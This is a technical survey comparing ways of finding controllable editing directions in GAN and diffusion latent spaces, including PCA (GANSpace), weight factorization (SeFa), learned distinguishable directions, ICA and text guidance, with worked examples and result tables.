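# Controllable directions in GAN and diffusion latent spaces: PCA, linear boundaries and text-guided editing compared

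## Image generators, latent spaces and editing directions

An image generator is a neural network that produces new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. Its input is a list of random numbers called the latent code, and all possible codes form the latent space. A small change to the code usually gives a small change to the picture. Some of these changes are easy to describe, such as a face turning to the left, looking older or smiling. An editing direction is a vector that produces one such change when added to the latent code or to the activations inside the network. Researchers have found editing directions by analysing the generator's statistics, by using labelled images and by using written descriptions. The resulting edits differ considerably in how much they change the rest of the picture.

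Most of this work concerns two families of generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) computes a picture in a single pass, while a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. Researchers developed the basic ideas about editing directions on GANs, which made the most convincing pictures until about 2021. Diffusion models have since overtaken them, and *Generative Models* (2026) describes diffusion transformers, their current form, as a dominant family of modern generators. GANs are still useful, however. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) surveys and benchmarks them with fields such as manufacturing and healthcare in mind, where training images are scarce.

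### GANs and the edit equation

A GAN consists of two networks that engineers train against each other. The generator G takes a latent code z, sampled from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training set. Training adjusts D to tell real images from generated ones, and adjusts G to make that harder:

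$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

At the theoretical optimum, generated images have the same distribution as real ones, and the discriminator D outputs 0.5 for every image. In practice, training can fall short of this. De Mitri and colleagues list mode collapse, in which the generator G outputs the same image whatever latent code it receives, among the usual failures. After training, editing uses only G.

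Nothing in this objective gives any coordinate of z a meaning, and no label for "smile" or "glasses" enters the training. It was therefore a small surprise when Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that arithmetic on latent codes worked. They took the idea from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) spells out the version for faces: the code for a man with glasses, minus a man without glasses, plus a woman without glasses, gives a woman with glasses. Single examples gave unstable results, so Radford and colleagues averaged the codes of three images for each concept. They also built a "turn" vector from averaged codes of faces looking left and faces looking right. Adding varying amounts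 of it to random faces rotated them. The paper shows all this in pictures and gives no success rate, but almost every later method refines the same operation:

$$I' = G(z + \alpha n)$$

Here n is the editing direction and α is the edit strength. At α = 0 the image is unchanged, a larger α gives a stronger edit, and a negative α reverses the edit.

A single step can easily change more than the editor wanted. Take an imaginary latent space with only two dimensions, and suppose that two attributes depend on the code z = (z₁, z₂) as follows:

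- age score = z₁
- glasses score = 0.6 z₁ + 0.8 z₂, with glasses appearing in the picture once the score passes 1

The age score rises fastest along n = (1, 0). A step of α = 2 from a face at (0, 0) moves the code to (2, 0) and raises the age score by 2, as intended. It also raises the glasses score by 1.2, and the older face now wears glasses. This is called entanglement, where changing one attribute brings unwanted changes in others, and its absence is called disentanglement.

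In this toy space, the choice of n causes the problem. Moving along (0.8, −0.6) instead leaves the glasses score unchanged, and a step of 2 still adds 1.6 to the age score. Getting the same amount of ageing as before takes a slightly longer step. However, this fix depends on both scores being linear in z, which is not guaranteed in real latent spaces.

### StyleGAN, BigGAN and their latent spaces

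Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, traced part of the problem to the training data. Suppose a training set contains women with short and long hair, but only short-haired men. The codes z follow a fixed distribution, so any region of the input space Z that sampling reaches has to yield a plausible image. If Z had one straight axis for sex and another for hair length, one corner would produce long-haired men, which the discriminator would mark as fake. Training therefore bends the mapping from Z to images until that corner disappears. As a result, a straight step in Z towards longer hair also shifts the image towards a different sex.

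Their generator, StyleGAN, gets round this by inserting a second space, W, whose distribution nobody fixes in advance. An image comes about in three stages:

1. A mapping network of eight layers turns z, a vector of 512 numbers, into w, another vector of 512 numbers.
2. For each layer of the main network, a learned affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) turns w into style values.
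3. The main network starts from a 4 × 4 grid of learned constants, the same for every image, and builds it up to 1024 × 1024 pixels over 18 layers. After each convolution it normalises every channel, meaning every feature map of the layer, and rescales and shifts it with the style values.

For a channel with activations x, mean μ and standard deviation σ, the last operation is

$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = y_s \, \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + y_b$$

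where y_s and y_b are the two style values for that channel. The normalisation wipes out the scale set by the layer before, so each style governs one convolution only, until the next one overrides it.

Because W can leave the missing corner empty, its axes can stay straighter. Karras and colleagues tested this with classifiers for 40 facial attributes. For each attribute, they labelled 200,000 generated faces, discarded the half on which the classifier was least confident, and measured how well a flat boundary in the latent space separated faces with the attribute from faces without it. Their score is 1 for perfect separation on all 40 attributes and rises as separation gets worse. The final StyleGAN scored 3.79 in W, compared with 10.78 for a traditional generator in Z. Discarding the ambiguous faces probably lowers both scores, but the gap between them is large.

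A straighter space still has many directions that mix attributes. Karras and colleagues computed the average code, which produces a sort of average face, and moved individual faces along the line through it. Moving a face part of the way towards the average, which they call truncation, tends to improve image quality but reduces variety. Moving it past the average produces what they call an "anti-face", in which viewpoint, glasses, age, colouring, hair length and often gender flip together.

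Every layer ordinarily receives the same w, but an editor can give each layer its own code. The space of these per-layer codes is called W+. Karras and colleagues copied the codes for some layers from one face to another. The coarse layers, up to a resolution of 8 × 8, transferred pose, face shape, general hair style and eyeglasses. The middle layers, up to 32 × 32, transferred smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and the remaining layers mainly transferred the colour scheme and fine texture. The style values computed from each layer's code form another space, S.

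Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, give the sizes of these spaces for StyleGAN2, the successor model, which needs only one style value per channel:

| Space | What a point in it is | Dimensions at 1024 × 1024 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Z | the random input | 512 |
| W | the code after the mapping network | 512 |
| W+ | one W code for each of 18 layers | 9,216 |
| S | one style value per channel | 9,088 |

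Of the 9,088 style values, 6,048 act on feature maps and 3,040 on the blocks that convert features to colours. Moving down the table gives an editor finer control but also more ways to leave the region on which the generator trained. When Wu and colleagues built W+ codes from 18 unrelated W codes, the pictures were somewhat less natural.

BigGAN, the other GAN that recurs in this literature, was introduced by Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. It generates many kinds of object with one network, so it takes a class label, such as "husky", alongside z. BigGAN splits z into chunks, one for each resolution, and joins each chunk to a vector for the class. The result sets the scales and shifts at that resolution, much as styles do in StyleGAN. BigGAN has no mapping network, so it has no W. All directions in its Gaussian Z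 are statistically alike, so variance in Z can't show which ones are useful for editing. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, therefore analysed BigGAN's inner activations and mapped the directions they found back into Z.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model has no single pass from code to picture, so it is less obvious what its latent code should be. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that most later systems build on. Training takes a real image x₀, picks a step t between 1 and 1,000 at random, and mixes the image with Gaussian noise ε:

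$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\, \epsilon$$

The constant a_t, which papers usually write as α_t or ᾱ_t, falls from nearly 1 at the first step, where the image is almost intact, to nearly 0 at the last, where only noise remains. The network ε_θ takes x_t and t as input and predicts the noise. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise.

Generating an image reverses this process, starting from pure noise x_T and repeatedly using the network's prediction to remove a little noise. Ho and colleagues' sampler also adds a little fresh noise at every step except the last. The same x_T can therefore produce quite different images, which makes it harder to compare an image before and after an edit.

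Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, removed the fresh noise. Their sampler, DDIM, works with the same trained network. Each step first estimates the clean image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - a_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

It then mixes that estimate with the predicted noise again, at the next lower noise level:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1 - a_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

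Every step is deterministic, so x_T determines the final image and can serve as a latent code. Song and colleagues found that the same x_T gave pictures with mostly the same high-level features whether the sampler took 20 steps or 1,000. Codes halfway between two values of x_T gave sensible intermediate pictures, as in a GAN.

A deterministic process can also be run backwards, from a real photograph to the noise that would have produced it. This is called inversion, and editing a real photograph with a diffusion model requires some form of it. DDIM inversion is only approximate. As *Lightning-Fast Image Inversion and Editing for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) explains, the exact backward step requires the noise prediction at x_t, but x_t is what the step is meant to find, so the method evaluates the network at the previous point instead. Smaller steps reduce the error. On 32 × 32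 images with pixel values from 0 to 1, Song and colleagues measured a mean squared reconstruction error of 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 1,000. However, a good reconstruction does not prove that the recovered noise is the original noise, and *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) states that no existing method had accurately recovered the noisy intermediate images.

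The noise predictor in these early models is a U-Net, a convolutional network whose first half shrinks the image to a small grid with many channels and whose second half expands it again. Skip connections carry detail directly from the first half to the second. The activations at the narrow middle, or bottleneck, collected over all denoising steps, are called h-space. Because the skip connections bypass the bottleneck, h-space only partly determines the image. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) are among those who looked for editing directions in h-space, in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*.

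Later models changed this design in two ways that affect editing. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved the denoising from pixels into the compressed space of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that shrink an image and restore it. A 256 × 256 colour image typically becomes a 32 × 32 grid with four channels. "Latent" in these models' name refers to this compressed image, which denoising produces, but the starting noise still serves as the latent code.

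The other change was replacing the U-Net with a transformer. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, cut the compressed image into small patches and processed them as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model processes text. Their largest model passes the tokens through 28 blocks of equal width and beat all earlier diffusion models on a standard benchmark. *oboro* (2025) dates the mainstream use of U-Nets to about 2023, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL as examples, and *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via $\mu$P* (2025) states that transformers have replaced them in advanced models. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a diffusion transformer has no explicit spatial structure built in and learns all of it from data. It also has no bottleneck, so methods that rely on the U-Net's bottleneck must intervene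 elsewhere to work on current models.

### Text: CLIP and guidance

Image editing came to use text largely through CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both output vectors in the same space. It was trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. According to *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023), training on a batch of N pairs raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. The trained model can then measure how well an image fits a sentence, even if the sentence describes something for which no labelled data set exists. Edits made from a text description, with no labels and no training for that particular edit, are called zero-shot.

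A text-to-image diffusion model uses text more directly. *A-STAR* (2023) describes the usual pipeline. A text encoder, often CLIP's, turns the prompt into vectors. The sampler draws random noise, and the network denoises it step by step while cross-attention layers feed in the prompt's vectors. A decoder then turns the result into pixels.

Conditioning alone often follows the prompt only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the standard remedy. During training, engineers replace the condition with an empty one, ∅, in a random fraction of cases, so that one network can predict noise both with a prompt c and without it. At each sampling step the network makes both predictions, and the sampler combines them:

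$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

Peebles and Xie use this form. Ho and Salimans write the same thing with a weight w, where s = 1 + w, so settings from papers with different conventions need to be converted before they are compared. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) explains that s = 0 ignores the prompt, s = 1 is ordinary conditional sampling, and s above 1 exaggerates the prompt's effect, which can improve the match to the text but reduces diversity.

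The bracket in the formula looks a lot like an editing direction. It is a vector pointing from "no prompt" to "this prompt", and s scales it roughly as α scales n. But the network recomputes the bracket for every image and every step.

### Where directions come from

Editing methods can be sorted by whether their directions are global or local. A global direction is the same vector for every image, like the "turn" vector of Radford and colleagues, while a local direction is computed anew for each image. A researcher can compute a global direction once, test it on thousands of faces and share it with others, but it has to work for all of those faces. A local direction can adapt to the image, but it must be computed for each one, and success on one image is weaker evidence of success on the next.

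Methods also differ in where they get their information:

- Variance or weights. GANSpace looks for the directions along which sampled codes vary most, and SeFa reads directions off the generator's weights. Neither needs labels, but a person has to look at each direction and decide what it does.
- Labels. InterFaceGAN uses attribute labels on generated images to find a boundary in latent space, for instance between smiling and unsmiling faces, and moves codes across it.
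- Text. The user describes the change, and CLIP or a text-conditioned diffusion model supplies the direction.

### Data sets and scores

Studies in this area use the same few image collections. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with labels for 40 attributes such as "smiling" and "grey hair", and CelebA-HQ is its high-resolution version. Karras and colleagues assembled FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs from Flickr that covers a wider range of ages, ethnicities and backgrounds but, they acknowledge, inherits Flickr's biases. LSUN contains scenes and objects, including bedrooms, cars and cats. ImageNet covers a thousand classes of objects and animals. Faces are the most common subject, largely because labels and attribute classifiers for them are easy to get, so there is much more evidence about editing directions for portraits than for anything else.

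Two measurements also recur. Re-scoring compares attribute classifiers' scores for an image before and after an edit. Fréchet inception distance (FID) uses the features of an image-recognition network to compare the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID is better.

FID is a poor guide to how editable a generator is. When Karras and colleagues put an eight-layer mapping network in front of a traditional generator, its FID improved from 5.25 to 4.87, but the separation score for the input space Z worsened from 10.78 to 170.29. At that score, straight boundaries in Z had almost stopped working.

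## Finding directions without labels: PCA and weight factorization in GANs

GANSpace ranks directions by the variance of sampled codes along them, and SeFa ranks them by their effect through the generator's weights. Neither method labels its directions, so a person still has to identify what each one changes, such as head rotation.

### PCA on sampled codes

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a cloud of points spreads out most. If the codes w have mean μ, their covariance matrix is

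$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[(w-\mu)(w-\mu)^T\big]$$

and their variance along a unit vector v is vᵀCv. The unit vector with the largest variance is the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue, and the eigenvalue equals that variance. The second component is the direction of largest variance at right angles to the first, and so on until the dimensions run out.

Take a space with two dimensions and the covariance matrix

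$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues solve (5 − λ)(2 − λ) − 4 = λ² − 7λ + 6 = 0, which gives 6 and 1. The corresponding unit eigenvectors are v₁ = (2, 1)/√5 ≈ (0.89, 0.45) and v₂ = (1, −2)/√5 ≈ (0.45, −0.89). The first component accounts for 6 of the 7 units of variance, or 86%. A step of one standard deviation along it adds √6 v₁ ≈ (2.19, 1.10) to the code.

Suppose the first coordinate controls age and the second controls glasses. The off-diagonal 2 in the matrix means that older faces tend to wear glasses. Moving along v₁ makes a face older and adds glasses, while moving along v₂ makes it older and removes glasses. PCA has described the cloud correctly, but neither component changes age or glasses alone.

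GANSpace applies this to real generators. For StyleGAN, Härkönen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Sample a million random inputs z.
2. Pass each one through the mapping network to get its code w.
3. Run PCA on the million codes, and collect the components as the columns of a matrix V.
4. Edit an image by changing its code to w' = w + Vx.

The vector x has one entry for each component. Each entry starts at zero and works as a slider, measured in standard deviations of its component. The computation takes about two minutes on a fast desktop PC.

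For BigGAN, which has no W, Härkönen and colleagues take the detour through the network's activations. They sample codes z_j, record the output y_j of the first linear layer for each, and run PCA on these outputs. Every sample then has a coordinate x_j^k on component k. For each component they look for the vector u_k in Z that best predicts the codes from those coordinates, using a fresh set of random codes:

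$$u_k = \arg\min_u \sum_j \big\| u\,x_j^k - z_j \big\|^2$$

Ordinary linear regression gives the vectors u_k, which form the columns of U in the edit z' = z + Ux. The computation reportedly took about 1.5 hours for BigGAN, where PCA on the first linear layer gave more useful controls than PCA on later layers. Similarly, for StyleGAN, PCA directly in W worked better than PCA on feature maps followed by regression.

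### Applying a direction to some layers only

Many of the raw components change several things at once. In the StyleGAN2 face model, the largest component, v₀, mainly changes apparent gender. The next one, v₁, turns the head but also changes gender expression and identity.

Härkönen and colleagues reduce this mixing by adding a component to the inputs of only some layers. They write E(v₁, 0–2) for moving along v₁ in layers 0, 1 and 2. The editor starts with 18 copies of w, one for each layer, adds a multiple of v₁ to the first three, and runs the generator. The head still turns, but gender expression and identity change much less. This fits an earlier finding by Karras and colleagues, who copied codes between faces and saw that the coarsest layers set the pose. The component v₁ alters the rest of the face mostly through later layers, which keep their original code here.

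The same trick turns other mixed components into usable controls:

- v₄ changes lighting along with age and hairstyle. In layers 5–17 alone it gives a cleaner change of lighting.
- v₁₀ in layers 7 and 8 changes hair colour.
- v₁₁ in layers 0–4 changes how high the hair stands above the forehead.

Finding good edits takes human effort. With 512 components and 18 layers, there are tens of thousands of ways to pair a component with a range of layers, and a person picks the good ones by trying sliders in an interface. The published edits are therefore a selection, and nobody has reported how many combinations were tried and dropped.

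In BigGAN, too, an editor can change the input to each layer separately. Härkönen and colleagues found controls for foliage, cloudiness and time of day this way, though they judged BigGAN's layers "more entangled" than StyleGAN's. The components looked the same whichever class they were computed from, and component 6 controlled zoom in every class tested. Later components could have different meanings in different classes. For example, a direction that makes the picture bluer might produce winter in one class and night in another.

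### What the components contain

In all the models Härkönen and colleagues examined, large changes of viewpoint and layout occurred only in about the first 20 components. Later components changed appearance, background and detail. In the face model, the geometric changes were all rotations and occurred within the first three components. No component moved the face sideways, because the training photographs had been aligned.

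The first 100 of the 512 components account for 85% of the variance in W, the first 200 for 92.5% and the first 400 for 98.5%. When the researchers projected random codes onto the first 100 components, the faces kept nearly all their overall appearance. The other 412 components made small adjustments to shape and tone.

PCA produces coordinates that are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. To test for independence, Härkönen and colleagues estimated the mutual information between pairs of coordinates, which is the number of bits of information one gives about the other. Single coordinates had entropies of 6.9 to 8.7 bits, and no pair shared more than 0.3 bits. Each coordinate had a single peak and looked close to Gaussian. W was therefore one slightly distorted Gaussian blob, although it could in principle have had separate clusters for faces with and without glasses.

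Near-independent coordinates are convenient for sampling, but a single direction can still change several attributes of the picture. For example, v₁ changes both gender expression and head angle, even though its coordinate is nearly independent of v₀'s.

The researchers compared principal components with random directions in a StyleGAN2 cat model. When they fixed the first eight principal coordinates and randomised the other 504, the cat's pose and the camera angle stayed roughly constant while the coat and background changed. Randomising the first eight and fixing the rest changed the pose but kept the coat and background. When they repeated the test with eight random directions instead of the components, almost everything could still change with those directions fixed, and randomising them changed almost nothing.

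This contrast is partly built in, because the first eight components carry far more variance than eight random directions, so randomising them was bound to have a bigger effect. But the difference in variance would not by itself explain why pose falls into one group and coat into the other. That separation is the more interesting result, though the evidence for it is a set of images without a quantitative measure.

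GANSpace's edits looked similar to those from supervised methods but were slightly more entangled. One edit, for instance, also removed a microphone and some hair. Härkönen and colleagues also found attribute combinations that the generator does not produce and limits on how far each slider can go, both of which are part of the wider limitations of GANs.

### SeFa: directions from the weights

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, skip the sampling. Their method, SeFa, starts from the fact that the first thing a generator does to its code is usually an affine transformation, y = Az + b. Moving the code along a unit vector n by an amount α gives

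$$A(z + \alpha n) + b = y + \alpha A n$$

The added term αAn does not depend on z, so the edit begins with the same change for every image. If An is zero, the edit has no effect. Shen and Zhou reason that the important directions are those for which An has a large norm, so they look for the unit vector n that maximises ‖An‖².

Since ‖An‖² = nᵀAᵀAn, this is the PCA problem again with AᵀA in place of the covariance matrix. A Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of the constraint that n has length 1:

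$$\mathcal{L} = n^T A^T A\, n - \lambda\,(n^T n - 1)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$A^T A\, n = \lambda n$$

So every candidate is an eigenvector of AᵀA. At an eigenvector, ‖An‖² equals its eigenvalue λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvectors are at right angles to one another, and Shen and Zhou use those with the next largest eigenvalues as further directions. The calculation takes less than a second.

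In StyleGAN, A maps w to the style values, and each layer has its own A. To cover several layers, SeFa stacks their matrices on top of each other before computing the eigenvectors. The choice of layers therefore comes before the search for directions, whereas GANSpace finds a component first and then tries it on different layers. In a car model, directions from the bottom layers tended to rotate the car, those from the middle layers changed its shape and those from the top layers changed its colour.

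Ten annotators also reviewed the top 50 directions from each group of layers in five models. For the bottom layers of the car model, they counted 10 directions with an obvious effect and 10 with a clear meaning. For the top layers of a street-scene model, the paper's caption lists 15 with an obvious effect and 36 with a clear meaning. These two labels are probably swapped, because a direction can hardly have a visible meaning without an obvious effect. If so, only 15 of the 36 directions with an obvious effect had a clear meaning.

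### When the two methods agree

SeFa ignores how the codes are distributed, and GANSpace in W ignores the weights that follow. For a generator like BigGAN, however, the two should give the same answer. Suppose z has the same variance σ² in every direction, with no correlations, and the first layer is linear. Write A in its singular value decomposition:

$$A = P S Q^T$$

The columns q_k of Q are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, so they are SeFa's directions. The covariance of the layer's output y is σ²AAᵀ, whose eigenvectors are the columns p_k of P. GANSpace's PCA therefore finds p_k, and a sample's coordinate on it is

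$$x_k = p_k^T A z = s_k\, q_k^T z$$

where s_k is the k-th singular value. Regressing z on this coordinate gives

$$u_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z\,x_k]}{\mathbb{E}[x_k^2]} = \frac{\sigma^2 s_k\, q_k}{\sigma^2 s_k^2} = \frac{q_k}{s_k}$$

This is SeFa's direction q_k with a different length. GANSpace therefore uses a million samples to estimate a direction that can be computed directly from the weights.

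In *OptGAN*, Zhang and Schomaker (2022) compared SeFa, GANSpace with 10,000 samples, and ordinary PCA on the rows of the weight matrix, which differs from SeFa mainly in subtracting the average row first. They tested the methods on DiverGAN, a GAN that generates pictures from captions and whose first layer is linear. The three methods found leading directions that looked almost identical, both on birds and on everyday scenes. Some pointed the opposite way, which doesn't matter because an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector.

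The agreement was worse on BigGAN. Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020), in *GAN "Steerability" Without Optimization*, computed the singular vectors q_k directly in 327 milliseconds. GANSpace took them 14 hours, mostly for the regression, compared with the 1.5 hours reported in the original paper. The GANSpace directions were not at right angles to each other, and several repeated the same effect. Averaged over the first 50 directions, a step of the same length changed the image by 0.054 with the singular vectors and 0.033 with GANSpace, measured by a perceptual distance computed from a neural network's features.

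A larger distance means a stronger edit, but not necessarily a cleaner one. It is harder to explain why GANSpace's directions are not orthogonal. Under the assumptions above they would be, so either the sampling and regression introduced errors or the set-up departed from those assumptions. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues do not isolate the cause.

In StyleGAN's W, there is no reason to expect GANSpace and SeFa to find the same directions. The mapping network gives the codes a covariance matrix C that is far from uniform. GANSpace takes the eigenvectors of C and SeFa takes those of AᵀA, and the two matrices are unrelated unless training happens to align them. With the C from the earlier example, GANSpace's first direction, along which the codes vary most, is (0.89, 0.45). If the next layer multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 3, AᵀA has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros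 elsewhere. SeFa's first direction, along which a step of fixed length has the largest immediate effect, is then (0, 1), which is 63 degrees from GANSpace's.

### How SeFa's edits score

Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with GANSpace on a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ faces. SeFa scored 0.38 in re-scoring and GANSpace scored 0.33. In a user study with 2,000 edits, people preferred SeFa's change to a given attribute 59% of the time and GANSpace's 41% of the time. FID was nearly equal, at 7.36 for SeFa and 7.43 for GANSpace. Shen and Zhou expected this because both methods use the same generator and edit equation.

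These results modestly favour SeFa. The re-scoring figure is a single number without an error bar, and it doesn't separate the intended change from side effects. The evidence on side effects comes from example pictures, in which SeFa kept identity and skin colour more stable when it turned the head.

The comparison with InterFaceGAN, which uses labels, is much more detailed. It used a Progressive GAN trained on CelebA-HQ, an older design that receives its latent code only at the first layer. Shen and Zhou moved 2,000 images along each direction and re-scored every attribute. The table gives the change in the attribute each direction was meant to control, followed by the largest change among the other three attributes listed.

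| Direction for | InterFaceGAN: intended change | InterFaceGAN: largest side effect | SeFa: intended change | SeFa: largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.53 | −0.09 (age) | 0.51 | −0.11 (gender) |
| Gender | 0.59 | 0.20 (age) | 0.55 | 0.46 (age) |
| Age | 0.50 | 0.35 (gender) | 0.34 | −0.25 (gender) |
| Eyeglasses | 0.24 | 0.37 (gender) | 0.09 | 0.55 (gender) |

For pose, SeFa did as well as the method with labels. For gender, it achieved about the same intended change but had more than twice the side effect on age. Both methods had difficulty with eyeglasses, and SeFa essentially failed, because its "eyeglasses" direction changed the gender score six times as much as the eyeglasses score.

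In Shen and Zhou's results for SeFa, the gender and eyeglasses rows are identical, with changes of 0.02 in pose, 0.55 in gender, 0.46 in age and 0.09 in eyeglasses. The direction listed under eyeglasses is therefore the gender direction, which also makes people look older. Shen and Zhou instead write that age and eyeglasses share a direction, and attribute this to the training data, in which older people wear glasses more often. But the age row is different, and moving along the age direction lowers the gender score. Moving along the smile direction changed the eyeglasses score by −0.16, a larger effect than the 0.09 from the direction listed under eyeglasses.

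Shen and Zhou's other explanation, that glasses are not a large variation, is more convincing. SeFa selects only directions with a large effect on the first layer's output, while glasses cover a small part of the picture and most faces don't have them. The failure seems specific to this generator, since Shen and Zhou also show SeFa removing glasses from real photographs using StyleGAN.

One advantage of going without labels is that SeFa could find directions for hair colour, brightness and several hairstyles, which Shen and Zhou had no classifiers for. InterFaceGAN was designed for yes-or-no attributes, and hairstyle isn't one.

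### Training directions to be told apart

PCA and SeFa are both based on the assumption that a good direction has a large effect. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, instead start from the idea that good directions should have effects that are easy to distinguish. Random directions tend to change several things slightly, so their effects look alike. A direction that only zooms is easy to tell apart from one that only changes the lighting.

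They turn this into a training task with two parts that learn together, while the generator G stays frozen. The first part is a list of K directions b₁, …, b_K, which start out arbitrary. The second is a network called the reconstructor. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Sample a code z, pick a direction number k at random, and pick a step size ε between −6 and 6, moving any value too close to zero out to 0.5 or −0.5.
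2. Generate the original image G(z) and the shifted image G(z + εb_k).
3. Show both images to the reconstructor, which has to guess k and ε.
4. Adjust the reconstructor and the directions to reduce the error of the guesses.

The loss is

$$L = \text{cross-entropy}(k, \hat{k}) + 0.25\,|\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}|$$

Without the second term, training can produce a direction that turns every face into the same picture, which is easy to recognise but useless for editing. Voynov and Babenko fix the length of each direction at 1 for a similar reason. When they left it free, the directions grew so long that all shifted images looked almost the same.

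To test the result, they measured how accurately the reconstructor guessed k and had eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision look at each direction on ten random codes. These assessors counted a direction as interpretable if it had the same effect on all ten codes and changed one easily named property. The baselines were random directions and the coordinate axes of Z, with a separate reconstructor trained for each.

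| | MNIST digits | Anime faces | CelebA-HQ faces | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy, coordinate axes | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy, trained | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Interpretable, random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Interpretable, coordinate axes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Interpretable, trained | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

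Training raised the reconstructor's accuracy in every case. It raised interpretability a lot on digits and anime faces, but hardly at all on real faces (0.30, against 0.29 for random directions) or on BigGAN (0.69, against 0.66 for the coordinate axes). On anime faces, the reconstructor could tell random directions apart 85% of the time although people found none of them interpretable, so directions that are easy to tell apart evidently need not mean anything to people.

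In BigGAN, the coordinate axes and the trained directions also differed in the kinds of change they made, which the average does not show. Among the interpretable coordinate axes, 17% changed geometry, such as zoom or rotation, compared with 45% of the interpretable trained directions. Training also produced a direction that turns the background white while leaving the object alone. Voynov and Babenko used it to label the pixels of generated images as object or background. They then trained a network on those labels to pick out the main object in real photographs, and the network was competitive with other methods that used the same amount of labelling.

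The number of directions, K, also affects how many are interpretable. With 15 directions on BigGAN, the reconstructor was right 99% of the time, but people found only five directions interpretable. With 120, accuracy dropped to 85% and the number of interpretable directions rose to 83, some of them duplicates. The reconstructor can tell 15 effects apart so easily that training does little to make each effect cleaner.

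Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022), in *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, applied the method to chest CT scans, which are expensive to label because radiologists must do it. They trained two generators on 246,016 slices from 1,010 patients. One was a GAN and the other a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress images into codes and reconstruct them while keeping the codes close to a Gaussian. The same eight directions appeared in every version of the experiment, including rotation, body width, breast size and the height of the slice within the chest. The last is notable because the generators were trained only on separate two-dimensional slices. One of the researchers, who had no medical training, labelled the directions, so a radiologist might have found more.

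Schön and colleagues also tested orthogonality, which PCA and SeFa impose on their directions. The edits became more entangled when the trained directions were required to be orthogonal. Voynov and Babenko had mixed results, with orthogonal directions working better on anime faces and BigGAN. The toy space used earlier to introduce entanglement shows why the requirement can hurt. In that space, the direction (0.8, −0.6) changes age without changing glasses, and (0, 1) changes glasses without changing age. The angle between them is about 127 degrees, so a method that requires orthogonal directions cannot return both.

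### Independent components instead of principal ones

If uncorrelated coordinates leave attributes mixed, a natural next step is independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose coordinates are as statistically independent as possible. ICA doesn't rank these directions by variance.

Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, replaced PCA with ICA in GANSpace. They generated 1,000 faces with StyleGAN2, applied one randomly chosen edit to each, and computed the FID between the unedited and edited faces. With edit strengths between −3 and 3, the FID was 25.26 for PCA, 25.48 for ICA with 20 components, and 20.13 for ICA with 100. With strengths between −6 and 6, it was 33.33 for PCA, 35.16 for ICA with 20 components, and 25.43 for ICA with 100. They judged by eye that the edits from 100 independent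 components were less entangled, and they found directions for weight, brightness and background that PCA had not given them.

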